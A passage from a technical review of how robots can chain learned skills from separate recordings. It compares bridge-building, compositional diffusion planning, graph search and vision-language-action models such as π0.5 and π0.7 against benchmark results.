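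In Scene, three of the eight methods scored 79% or 80% with almost no variation between runs, which suggests that they solved four of the five tasks and always failed the same one. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports success rates of up to 100% on the fourth Scene task and 96% on the fifth, so the remaining task may be solvable, and other methods may already have a higher average.

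## Building the missing connections explicitly

In the drawer example, one recorded step from O′ (gripper on the handle) to O (arm at rest) was enough to join otherwise disconnected recordings. Some methods construct such steps, either by adding new actions to the training data or by planning a route through the recorded behaviour when the robot is about to act.

### Adding checked bridges to the data

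Ren, Hou and Song, in *NEEDLEWORK*, insert short sequences of new actions, called *bridges*, between recorded observations. Their method, NEEDLE, uses camera images, the robot's own position readings and a label for whether each episode succeeded. It works like this:

1. Choose a source and a target. The target is an observation from which a recording went on to succeed. The source can come from earlier in the same recording, from another successful recording or from a failed one. The software considers only targets whose images resemble the source.
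2. Propose actions. An *inverse dynamics model*, a network that generates actions leading from one observation to another, proposes eight sequences of up to 23 actions.
3. Check them. A second network, the *verifier*, receives the source, the target and the proposed actions. After each action, it estimates whether the robot would have reached the target by then.
4. Keep at most one accepted bridge per source, choosing the one with the shortest total route to success.
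5. Train a diffusion policy by imitation on the bridges and the original successful demonstrations.

Both networks learn from short segments of recorded episodes. Any two observations up to 23 steps apart in the same episode provide a reachable target and the actions that reach it, even if the episode later failed. For negative examples, the verifier gets the same actions paired with a target further ahead or in another episode. Each of its positive examples therefore comes from a single episode, although many of the bridges it has to judge connect two different episodes.

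A bridge between two successful recordings must also save time. If the source recording has R_s steps left, the target recording has R_t steps left and the bridge takes ℓ steps, the gain is

gain = R_s − (ℓ + R_t)

Suppose the robot fumbled in one recording and needed another 200 steps, while the target recording needed 120. A 15-step bridge between them then has a gain of 200 − (15 + 120) = 65 steps. If the target recording needed 190 steps, the gain would be −5, and NEEDLE would reject the bridge. A failed source recording has no successful continuation to compare with, so NEEDLE picks the shortest route.

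A bridge has no images of its own, so each training example pairs a recorded image, taken at or shortly before the source, with any recorded actions up to the source, followed by the bridge's actions. The example stops where the bridge ends because the robot may land slightly off target. From there, the policy relies on what it learned from the target recording. When Ren and colleagues instead appended the target recording's actions to the bridge, success on a simulated task called Square fell from 47.2% to 42.0%.

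### How much the bridges helped

The real-robot tests used two arms to fold a sweater and to put a dish in a rack, with 50 trials per policy on each task. NEEDLE beat the strongest baseline by 24 percentage points on the sweater and 18 on the dish (12 and 9 more successes). With this many trials, chance could produce a difference of up to about 20 points, so the dish result is uncertain by itself. The average gain of 21 points across both tasks is well beyond chance. The baseline policies mostly failed by repeating a clumsy movement from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve.

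In simulation, the researchers also compared NEEDLE with IDQL, which samples actions from a cloned diffusion policy and picks the one with the highest value under implicit Q-learning. On three tasks with 40 uneven demonstrations and 150 failures each, NEEDLE had a higher average success rate than IDQL and every other baseline. Its lead over the best competitor on each task averaged 6.9 points.

The gains were smaller when the demonstrations were already close to optimal. In the table below, AWR is cloning weighted by the same learned values that IDQL uses.

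| Task | Plain diffusion policy | AWR | IDQL | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 62.0% | 52.7% | 49.3% | 63.3% |
| Three-piece assembly | 51.3% | 47.3% | 43.3% | 55.3% |
| Threading | 46.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 46.0% |

NEEDLE gained at most four points over plain cloning, and IDQL did worse than cloning on all three tasks. In theory, value learning should help little when the data is near-perfect, so IDQL's scores here are weak evidence about its ability to join recordings. IDQL also chooses only among actions generated by its cloned policy, the same limit Huang and colleagues found at the handoff.

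Without the verifier, success on Transport, a simulated two-arm task, fell from 53.2% to 20.4%, even though Ren and colleagues trained the policy on the same number of bridges. When they replayed bridges in the simulator, about 78% of the accepted ones on Transport ended within 5 cm of the target, compared with about 17% of the rejected ones. The verifier was less reliable on the other two tasks, where 76% and 61% of accepted bridges ended within 5 cm. The policy still improved on those tasks, perhaps because it could correct small misses as it acted.

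### Would a bridge open the drawer?

None of these tests requires the robot to join two tasks that no recording shows together. Every dataset includes successful demonstrations of the whole task, and the bridges remove detours, combine good parts of different attempts or lead back from failures. The results show that constructed joins can improve performance on a known task, but not that they can produce a new sequence of skills.

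NEEDLE could in principle handle the drawer data if someone labelled every opening as a failed attempt to retrieve the object. A bridge from O′ to O would then connect a failed episode to a successful one, and letting go of the handle and backing away might fit within 23 actions. In the simulated experiments, however, the only recorded actions from failed episodes that the policy trained on were the few that led directly into a bridge. Trained that way, it would learn to let go of the handle but might not learn to approach it. Training on all the prior recordings would fix this, but it would also teach the policy to close drawers and put things down in front of them.

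### Generating segments that overlap

A planner can also construct a complete route when the robot needs one. CompDiffuser, the method that Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, introduced, trains a diffusion model on short recordings and uses it to generate several overlapping segments at once. If τ₁ to τ_K are the segments, the model treats the probability of a whole path as proportional to

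p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) × p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) × … × p(τ_K | τ_{K−1}, goal)

Each segment depends only on its neighbours, so the model never needs a full-length example. Planning works like this:

1. Fill all K segments with random noise.
2. Remove a little noise from each segment in turn. The network sees the parts that overlap with the neighbouring segments, and it also sees the start for the first segment and the goal for the last.
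3. Repeat until no noise remains. Because each segment adapts to its neighbours throughout, the overlaps gradually come to agree.
4. Blend the overlaps into one path.
5. Use an inverse dynamics model to turn the path into actions, and plan again if the robot strays too far from it.

With segments of 160 steps that overlap by 64, eight segments make a path of 832 steps.

Luo and colleagues tested CompDiffuser on OGBench mazes, where the agent crosses at most four squares in each recording but may have to cross up to 30 in a test. In the largest mazes, it succeeded in 68% of attempts with a point agent, 65% with a simulated four-legged "ant" and 67% with a humanoid. The best value-based methods reached 50%, 21% and 12% respectively. CompDiffuser also solved every maze from the tests by Ghugare and colleagues, whereas swapping goals between recordings had reached at most 39% in the largest of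 them.

One of the tests, AntSoccer, resembles the drawer problem. Some recordings show the ant walking without a ball and others show it dribbling one. In the test, it has to walk to the ball and then dribble it to a goal. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompDiffuser succeeded in 69% of attempts in an open arena and 17% in a maze, compared with 24% and 4% for the best methods without diffusion planning. Part of the remaining difficulty is carrying out the plan. When the researchers gave the ant's controller real recorded dribbles to follow, the ball ended up in the right place only 33% of the time.

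### When the overlaps agree but the plan is wrong

Neighbouring segments can follow incompatible routes. If one passes to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right, averaging them in the overlap produces a path straight through it. In the largest ant maze, only 15–60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided the walls, depending on the task. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how such planners merge segments. Moving an overlap changes what the rest of the segment should look like, but the merging step ignores this effect, so it generally does not move towards the most likely path under any single model of whole paths. The paper's method accounts for the effect with little extra computing time.

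Lee and colleagues instead check a draft plan by adding noise to it and testing whether the diffusion model can restore it. The model restores a familiar path well, but it pulls a path through an obstacle towards one side or the other. Their planner, RCD, adjusts the plan to reduce both this restoration error and the disagreement between segments. In the largest ant maze, it succeeded 56% of the time when reducing only the disagreement, 79% when reducing only the restoration error, and 89% when reducing both. A good match where segments join is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole plan will work.

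This matters more when a robot has to do things in a particular order. *Coarse-to-Fine Compositional Diffusion for Long-Horizon Planning* (Park, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that on OGBench's Scene tasks, CompDiffuser succeeded in 13% of attempts and goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning in 51%. The paper's own planner, CoFi, first pulls all the segments towards a shared rough outline, then adds some noise and restores the detail. It reached 63%, below the 77% that TRL, a value-based method, scored with exact positions and compact goals.

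RCD did better at moving cubes, with success rates of 85%, 60% and 55% for two, three and four cubes. The best results from value learning with task rewards were 81%, 72% and 54%. But a controller trained by value learning produced RCD's actions on these tasks, so its scores reflect both approaches.

All these planners work best when a few numbers describe the state. CompDiffuser's success rate in the largest ant maze fell from 65% to 28% when it planned all 29 numbers describing the ant instead of just its position. With camera images in a smaller maze, its success rate was 15%, and RCD's was 18%. Execution was again part of the problem, since the image-based controller reached the end of only 30% of recorded paths.

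### Searching a graph of recorded states

Graph search treats recorded states as points on a map. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a trained policy. The method samples states from the policy's dataset, uses the policy's value function to estimate the number of steps between every pair, and finds the shortest route to the goal. The policy then follows this route one nearby target at a time, without further training.

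The main danger is a false shortcut, such as a short estimated distance between two points on opposite sides of a wall. Opryshko and colleagues find that value functions are much more consistent over short distances than long ones, so they penalise long hops. A hop of x steps has a weight of x if it is within a trusted distance D, and x × 1000^(x/D) if it is longer. If D is 20, ten hops of 10 steps have a total weight of 100, while a single hop of 30 has a weight of about 950,000. The search then uses a long hop only when no chain of short ones exists.

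The table compares graph search with diffusion planning in the largest OGBench mazes with short recordings. HIQL is the two-level value-based policy.

| Robot | HIQL | HIQL with graph search | CompDiffuser | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0% | 81% | 68% | 100% |
| Ant | 1% | 79% | 65% | 89% |
| Humanoid | 4% | 78% | 67% | 62% |

These scores come from different papers, and some vary with who ran the test. Luo and colleagues list 21% for HIQL with the ant, and Lee and colleagues measured only 44% for CompDiffuser with the humanoid. Even so, HIQL's large improvement shows that its values already contained much of the information needed for the joins. The policy failed because it had to aim directly at a distant goal.

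Graph search did not help with robot-arm tasks. Opryshko and colleagues give three conditions for it to work: the task must require long-range stitching, the policy must be reliable over short distances, and the data must cover the states in between. The test goals for the arm lay outside the recorded states, so the data did not meet the third condition. In the drawer example, a graph would have the same gap between O′ and O as the recordings unless the policy could already make that move. *Plan First, Diffuse Later* (2026) uses graph search to choose the route and diffusion to fill in the movements.

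*Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks* (Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa, 2026) applies graph search to a real robot arm. The method summarises each demonstration as a series of regions, each with a typical direction of movement, then connects the regions in a graph and searches it for a route. Using three separate demonstrations, the arm performed two tasks that nobody had demonstrated. The demonstrations must share a workspace. The graph only describes where the arm moves, so a drawer task would also need a way to represent whether the drawer is open.

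### Learned models and skill primitives

Model-based stitching is an older way to add connections to a dataset. The version that Ren and colleagues used as a baseline searches for a similar state in another recording and proposes one action to reach it. It accepts the join only if a learned dynamics model predicts that the action will work, the new state looks familiar, and its value is higher. The method therefore needs both an accurate dynamics model and accurate values. Its original form also relied on exact simulator states, which a real robot with cameras does not have.

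*OPAL* also relies on value learning to connect behaviours, but it shortens the task. It first extracts *primitives*, short behaviours that recur in unlabelled data. As in the method of Rosete-Beas and colleagues, offline reinforcement learning then chooses among these behaviours instead of single actions. Unlike the skills that a language-based planner calls by name, primitives need no labels. Restricting the policy to primitives also keeps it close to recorded behaviour. But *OPAL* can learn only behaviours that appear often enough in the data, so it cannot learn a primitive for letting go of the handle if no recording shows that movement.

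### Costs and errors

An explicit bridge is a short list of actions between two known observations. A person can replay it, see where it ends and delete it if it misses the second observation. A Q-function has no separate bridges to inspect, and an error at one state spreads to the states before it. A bad bridge mainly affects training examples near its source, though many bad bridges can do a lot of damage, as the verifier results on Transport show.

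The methods also differ in when they need computing time. For each simulated task, NEEDLE took 2–4 hours to train the inverse dynamics model, 6–11 GPU-hours to train the verifier and about two hours to find bridges, but it adds no computation when the robot acts. In the largest mazes, RCD took about 5 seconds to make a plan and CompDiffuser 8–9 seconds, while a related diffusion planner that searches through many candidates took 45–57 seconds. Graph search took less than a second. A delay of several seconds may be acceptable before a task starts, but it is too long when an object is slipping from the gripper.

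A join can be physically possible and still lead somewhere unreliable. NEEDLE's gain formula counts the steps left in a successful recording as if the success would repeat. Suppose one target led to a lucky side grasp in 50 steps and another to a dependable grasp from above in 70. If the bridges to both targets were equally long, NEEDLE would choose the side grasp. An accurate Q-function would average over successes and failures and rate the grasp from above higher.

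Graph search can make the same mistake. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *path mirage* for a route that looks reliable because of luck in a few recordings. Their planner checks every place the recordings went after a given point and rejects the connection if even one of those places has no route to the goal. In the drawer task, this rule could rule out a good grasp because one recorded attempt knocked the object out of reach.

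## Large robot models trained on demonstrations

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) might be able to chain skills without planners, bridges or value learning. They learn by imitating demonstrations of many tasks, and most start from a network already trained on images and text from the web. If an object is in a closed drawer, a person or a language model could tell the robot to open the drawer and then take the object out. The robot would not need a value function to discover that opening the drawer is useful. But somebody has to label the recordings with instructions, and the robot still has to start each skill from wherever the last one ended.

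### Nineteen new pairs of skills

Zhang and colleagues' RoboCombine benchmark tests this directly with 19 two-stage tasks. Fifteen combine two placing or arranging skills, and four end with the robot turning a switch.

The researchers first took a VLA that had learned separate skills and trained it further on a mixture of separate skills and whole sequences. It then completed 40.0% of the sequences it had trained on, 15.0% of new ones that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% of new ones with no overlap.

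They then tested four models trained only on separate skills, with 20 attempts at each pair. In the easiest version, the benchmark gave the model one instruction at a time and switched to the next at exactly the right moment.

| Model | Single skills | Order and timing supplied | Order supplied, timing predicted | One instruction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
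| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The single-skill figures are averages over all 50 training tasks. If both skills in a pair succeeded independently at these rates, Motus would complete about 79% of the pairs and π0.5 about 68%. Poor planning cannot explain the shortfall, because the benchmark supplied the plan. Fast-WAM was the best at single skills but completed less than a third as many pairs as Motus, so single-skill success does not predict the ranking on pairs.

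### The start-state gap

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a *start-state gap*, a mismatch between the standard states where each skill begins in training and the handoff states where it begins in the test. In the drawer example, this is the difference between O′ and O.

The gap depends on the pair of tasks. Motus turned a switch in 84% of attempts when that was the whole task. It put bread in a basket and then turned the switch in 35% of attempts, but it never turned the switch after placing a container, a fan or a phone, in 60 attempts across those three pairs.

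To narrow the gap, the researchers widened the range of states from which each skill starts in training:

1. Collect states from the late parts of successful single-skill recordings, when the arm and objects are likely to look as they would at a handoff.
2. For each skill, keep the states from which the robot can still perform it.
3. Restart the skill from those states in the simulator and record the result.
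4. Train on equal numbers of recordings from the standard starts and the new ones.

No recording shows two skills in a row. The researchers applied this to a π0.5 model and compared it with two alternatives. One changed the starting states at random, and the other moved the arm back to its standard pose between skills but left the objects alone. The reported rates also reveal how often each version completed the first skill:

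| Version of π0.5 | First skill completed | Second completed, given the first | Both completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 133/380 | 7.5% | 2.63% |
| Random changes to the start | 128/380 | 12.5% | 4.21% |
| Arm reset between skills | 121/380 | 29.8% | 9.47% |
| Wider starting states | 173/380 | 39.9% | 18.16% |

Resetting the arm between skills, as the 2020 drawer scripts did, roughly quadrupled the success rate of the second skill, so the arm's pose accounts for much of the trouble at the handoff. Training on a wider range of starting states helped more and needed no reset. These are strictly handoff-state failures, because the model had learned the skill and received the right instruction at the right time, but its training didn't cover the states between the two skills.

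However, the gap does not explain every failure. The original model completed the first skill in only 35% of attempts, although nothing had yet disturbed the starting pose. π0.5 completes the same skills about 80% of the time when performing them separately. Perhaps the combined scenes look unfamiliar because they have to contain the objects for both tasks. Almost half of the advantage of wider starts over resetting the arm came from the second skill, and the rest from completing the first skill more often.

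The repair also requires new recordings. A simulator can restart a skill from any stored state, but on a real robot somebody would have to demonstrate each skill from more starting positions. This is still far less work than demonstrating every pair of skills, because each new recording shows only one skill.

### A language model that calls skills

A language model can also choose the order of the skills. In Zhang and colleagues' system, it turns a command into a sequence of skills chosen from a list. The VLA then carries out one skill at a time, while a small network uses the camera image to estimate how far the current skill has progressed and triggers the switch to the next. The language model can already work out that a drawer must be open before anyone can take something out, so the system does not have to learn the order by passing value backwards from a reward. But this approach needs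 named skills, which unlabelled recordings do not provide. A language model given only the command also cannot determine whether the arm will be in a workable position when the next skill starts.

The researchers tested the approach on a real two-armed robot. The order of the skills was fixed in advance, and the small network chose when to switch between them. They trained π0.5 on 16 skills, with 40 to 120 recordings of each, and tested it on 13 sequences of two to five skills. One sequence, opening the drawer and then taking out a persimmon and putting it on a plate, closely resembles the drawer problem.

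The robot's average score on this task was 0.82 out of 1. Each attempt earned 0.2 for starting the first skill, 0.5 for completing it, 0.7 for switching to the second and 1 for finishing, so two of the five attempts must have finished and three must have stopped after the switch. When the skills were tested separately, the robot opened the drawer in ten of ten attempts and took out the persimmon in six of ten, so two successes in five do not suggest that switching between skills did much harm. COG did better on its own drawer task, but it had far more grasp recordings and only one task to learn.

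Across all 13 sequences, this method scored 0.67, compared with 0.16 when the same kind of model received the whole command at once. Training on complete sequences raised the score for whole commands to 0.35, but the gain came only from the sequences used in training and some that resembled them. On the four sequences that did not overlap with the training sequences, the score for whole commands fell from about 0.18 to 0.05, while giving the skills one at a time scored 0.77. Widening the range of starting states, with the timing also supplied, raised the average from 0.75 to 0.80, a small change given five attempts per sequence.

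### When the picture overrides the instruction

A VLA can also fail because it ignores the instruction. Yang and colleagues, who describe the vision shortcut, demonstrated four tasks in which a robot puts a cube on a plate of the same colour. They then told the robot to make the 12 mixed-colour pairs. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of attempts at the demonstrated pairs and 8.4% of attempts at the others. GR00T N1.7, another VLA, fell from 98.8% to 1.1%. The demonstrations make this mistake likely, since the rule "put each cube on the plate that matches it" fits all of them.

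Giving instructions one at a time did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained π0.5 on separate picking and placing segments and then gave it the two instructions in order, it completed 25.7% of the new pairs. With a button press as a third step, it completed 5.8%.

Their remedy, CRAFT, creates training examples for pairs that nobody demonstrated:

1. Take a recorded image of the arm reaching for the yellow cube, and change the instruction to ask for the green cube on the yellow plate.
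2. Let the network compute an internal code for the skill it should now perform, in this case picking up the green cube.
3. Insert this code into the network's calculation for a different recording, in which the arm really does pick up a green cube.
4. Train the code so that the network predicts the actions in that recording.

The changed instruction gets a correct training signal, although no recording shows what the arm should do in the original image. CRAFT also includes examples in which only a later step changes, so that the network learns to continue with the current one. π0.5 succeeded on 14.7% of the new pairs when trained with changes to the current step alone, and on 84.2% with both kinds of example. On three-step tasks, CRAFT raised success from 0.7% to 62.6%. On a real arm, success on new pairs rose from 9 of 60 attempts to 43 of 60, while each version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts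 at the demonstrated pairs.

*AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. π0.5 scored 93–99% on the tasks it had trained on, but 35.5% and 46.6% on two sets of tasks that recombined familiar steps. The two lower scores rose to 64.2% and 73.3% when training also used the separate steps of each demonstration and hid the wrist camera's view while the arm carried an object. Both changes reuse existing demonstrations, so at least part of the failure came from how the model learned, not from movements missing from the demonstrations.

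### Training with more context

The main evidence that scale can produce new combinations comes from π0.7, a model with about five billion parameters from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. Its data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, videos of people, material from the web, and recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, argue that plain imitation would blend the good and bad behaviour in such a mixture. They therefore attach extra information to the recordings:

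- *Step instructions* describe the current step, such as "open the fridge door", in addition to the overall task.
- *Quality information* gives the length of the episode, a score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch.
- *Subgoal images* show what the cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step.

Training randomly leaves out parts of this information so that the model can also work without them. When the robot runs, the software specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast episode. A separate image-generating model can produce new subgoal images from the current camera views at least every four seconds.

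Conditioning a policy on a high quality score resembles conditioning it on a high return, but it can also work when the drawer is closed. The score describes how well the robot did the recorded task, so a clean drawer opening can score 5 even if nobody took anything out afterwards. The score does not indicate whether opening the drawer is the right thing to do now, so a person or another model has to specify that in the step instruction.

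Ai and colleagues tested the effect of the quality information in a controlled experiment on folding laundry. They trained eight models, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their folding data, each with and without this information. Adding worse recordings kept improving performance when the models had the quality information, but could make the models worse when they didn't.

### An air fryer and a shirt

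The best-known test was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. The company's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when given a single instruction, the robot did only part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, for example by telling it to open the air fryer and then to pick up the sweet potato.

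Ai and colleagues then used the spoken steps from several such sessions to train a second model that gives the instructions itself. On five unfamiliar tasks, this system did about as well as the robot did with a live coach, without new recordings of arm movements. A person therefore first had to supply the sequence of steps for the robot to carry out.

The results are hard to judge precisely. For the air fryer, the researchers award one point each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing it. They report average progress instead of the share of complete successes, and do not give the number of attempts. They report typical success rates of 60–80% on unseen tasks or tasks new to a particular robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks.

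Another test, in which the robot had to take a plate out of the microwave and put it in the fridge, came closer to requiring a new sequence. The training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but the company had collected no recordings of the reverse. Ai and colleagues found that the generated subgoal images were critical for success in this test, perhaps because they made the robot less likely to repeat the order in the training data.

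For the shirt-folding test, the company had recorded folding on small, light arms and tested π0.7 on a pair of much larger industrial arms that had never folded laundry. The robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who also had not folded a shirt with those arms before, succeeded in 80.6%. Each operator made three attempts, but no number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so one of these figures must be slightly off. The researchers do not report how many attempts the robot made. Matching skilled operators is impressive, but the result shows transfer of a known task to a new body, since the data already contained the order of the folding steps.

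### What counts as new

Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer. DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, also contained relevant material. The company describes these episodes as quite different from what its robot did in the test.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. The DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. On this reading, the model may have adapted an existing example instead of composing a new task from separate skills.

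Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which tasks are new, because the dataset is so large that related behaviour may appear under another label or as part of a different task. They argue that compositional generalisation essentially means recombining familiar parts, and that if a user can ask for a task and have it done, the practical benefit is the same whether or not the task is new.

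That is a fair defence of the model's usefulness, but it does not establish whether a robot can learn to chain skills from recordings of each skill separately. If one recording shows a drawer being opened and an object being put in, the training data already includes how one skill leads into the next. The robot still has to adapt that recording to its own arms and to a sweet potato, which is difficult, but it does not have to work out how to connect the skills. The 2020 drawer experiment was far narrower, but its designers knew that no recording contained the whole sequence.

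### Why the results differ

The poor results on RoboCombine do not directly contradict the better ones for π0.7. Zhang and colleagues did not test π0.7, and the two sets of results are consistent for π0.5. It almost never completed a pair on RoboCombine, and it also did very badly when Ai and colleagues coached it through their long kitchen tasks.

The difference most likely comes from what the recordings contain between skills. Each of RoboCombine's training recordings shows one skill from a standard start. Many of π0.7's recordings show long household tasks, which annotators divided into steps. A step such as "pick up the plate" starts wherever the previous step ended, so the training data includes many natural transitions between steps, though not necessarily the one tested. This would have much the same effect as deliberately widening the range of starting states, though nobody has isolated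 that effect in π0.7.

Variety in the data matters. Ai and colleagues trained one version of their model without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse than the second on short unfamiliar tasks.

The tests also differ in the help available to the robot. RoboCombine supplies a fixed instruction for each skill and switches instructions when the first skill is complete. A human coach can break a task into smaller steps, and π0.7 can also receive pictures of the intended result. Scoring differs too, as RoboCombine counts only complete sequences in the right order, while the kitchen tests give credit for partial progress. This can make a large difference. In the persimmon test, a progress score of 0.82 corresponded to a success rate of 40%.

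### Where value learning enters these models

π0.7 learned partly from the results of reinforcement learning. In 2025, Physical Intelligence had trained specialist models called π\*0.6 to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. Their training method, Recap, starts from a VLA and works roughly like this:

1. Let the robot try the task and record its attempts.
2. Use a value function to estimate the *advantage* of each recorded action, meaning how much better it was than expected.
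3. Train the VLA to imitate the recordings, with an input that indicates whether each action had a high advantage.
4. Ask the trained model for high-advantage actions, and repeat with new recordings if necessary.

Recordings from these specialists became part of π0.7's training data. The general model matched their success rates and was faster than they were at folding varied laundry and building boxes. When Ai and colleagues removed all recordings of earlier models at work, performance on these tasks fell. But these tests, like those of Recap itself, measured how reliably and quickly the models did known tasks.

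Recap learns only from actions the robot has already taken. In 2026, researchers proposed using values to improve the new actions a VLA generates. This is difficult because many VLAs are flow policies, and pushing such a policy towards higher values through all its noise-removing steps can make training unstable. *Q-VGM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update of this kind cut average success on LIBERO from 84.6% to 36.1%.

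Q-VGM avoids this by working on actions that are almost finished. It moves each action up to three small steps in the direction that should raise its Q-value, and keeps a step only if the value rises. It then trains the VLA to produce the improved action directly. Q-VGM learns the Q-function from recorded attempts using implicit Q-learning.

*OVOGO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates several actions for each recorded image and trains the VLA towards those with above-average values. It also trains the Q-function to rank a successful recorded action above slightly altered copies of it. On RoboTwin, the simulator that RoboCombine builds on, the starting model succeeded in 60.7% of attempts. Value learning raised this to 68.2% with the ranking, but only to 61.0% without it. Without the ranking, the values were apparently accurate enough for judging a situation but not for choosing between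 similar movements.

Both teams ran their methods offline on real robots and compared them with their own versions of Recap:

| Real-robot test | Before | Recap | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (OVOGO) | 9/20 | 13/20 | 16/20 |
| Three two-armed tasks (Q-VGM) | 40/60 | 48/60 | 59/60 |

Each test used a task that the model had already learned from demonstrations, and Q-VGM's attempts began from familiar starting positions. The results show that offline values can make a VLA more reliable, but neither test required a new sequence. On one group of simulated LIBERO tasks, Q-VGM reached 88.9% with implicit Q-learning and 87.8% with conservative Q-learning. A Q-function that merely averages over the recorded behaviour did almost as well, at 87.0%, which suggests that these tasks required little stitching.

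*OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the handoff problem. It divides recordings wherever the gripper opens or closes and treats the end of each segment as an intermediate goal. It rewards progress for each completed segment and uses a vision-language model to identify which segments of a failed attempt reached their goals. The VLA then learns by weighted cloning, alongside ordinary imitation of successful demonstrations.

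To test recovery, the researchers disturb the robot mid-task, for example by forcing its gripper open after a grasp or pushing the arm off course. They report that OGPO recovers better than ordinary fine-tuning. The task is still a known one, but the robot has to continue from a state that the demonstrations never reached, as it must when one skill leaves it in an awkward position for the next. RoboCombine would be a natural next test for all three methods because it would show whether better values also help when the sequence of skills is new.
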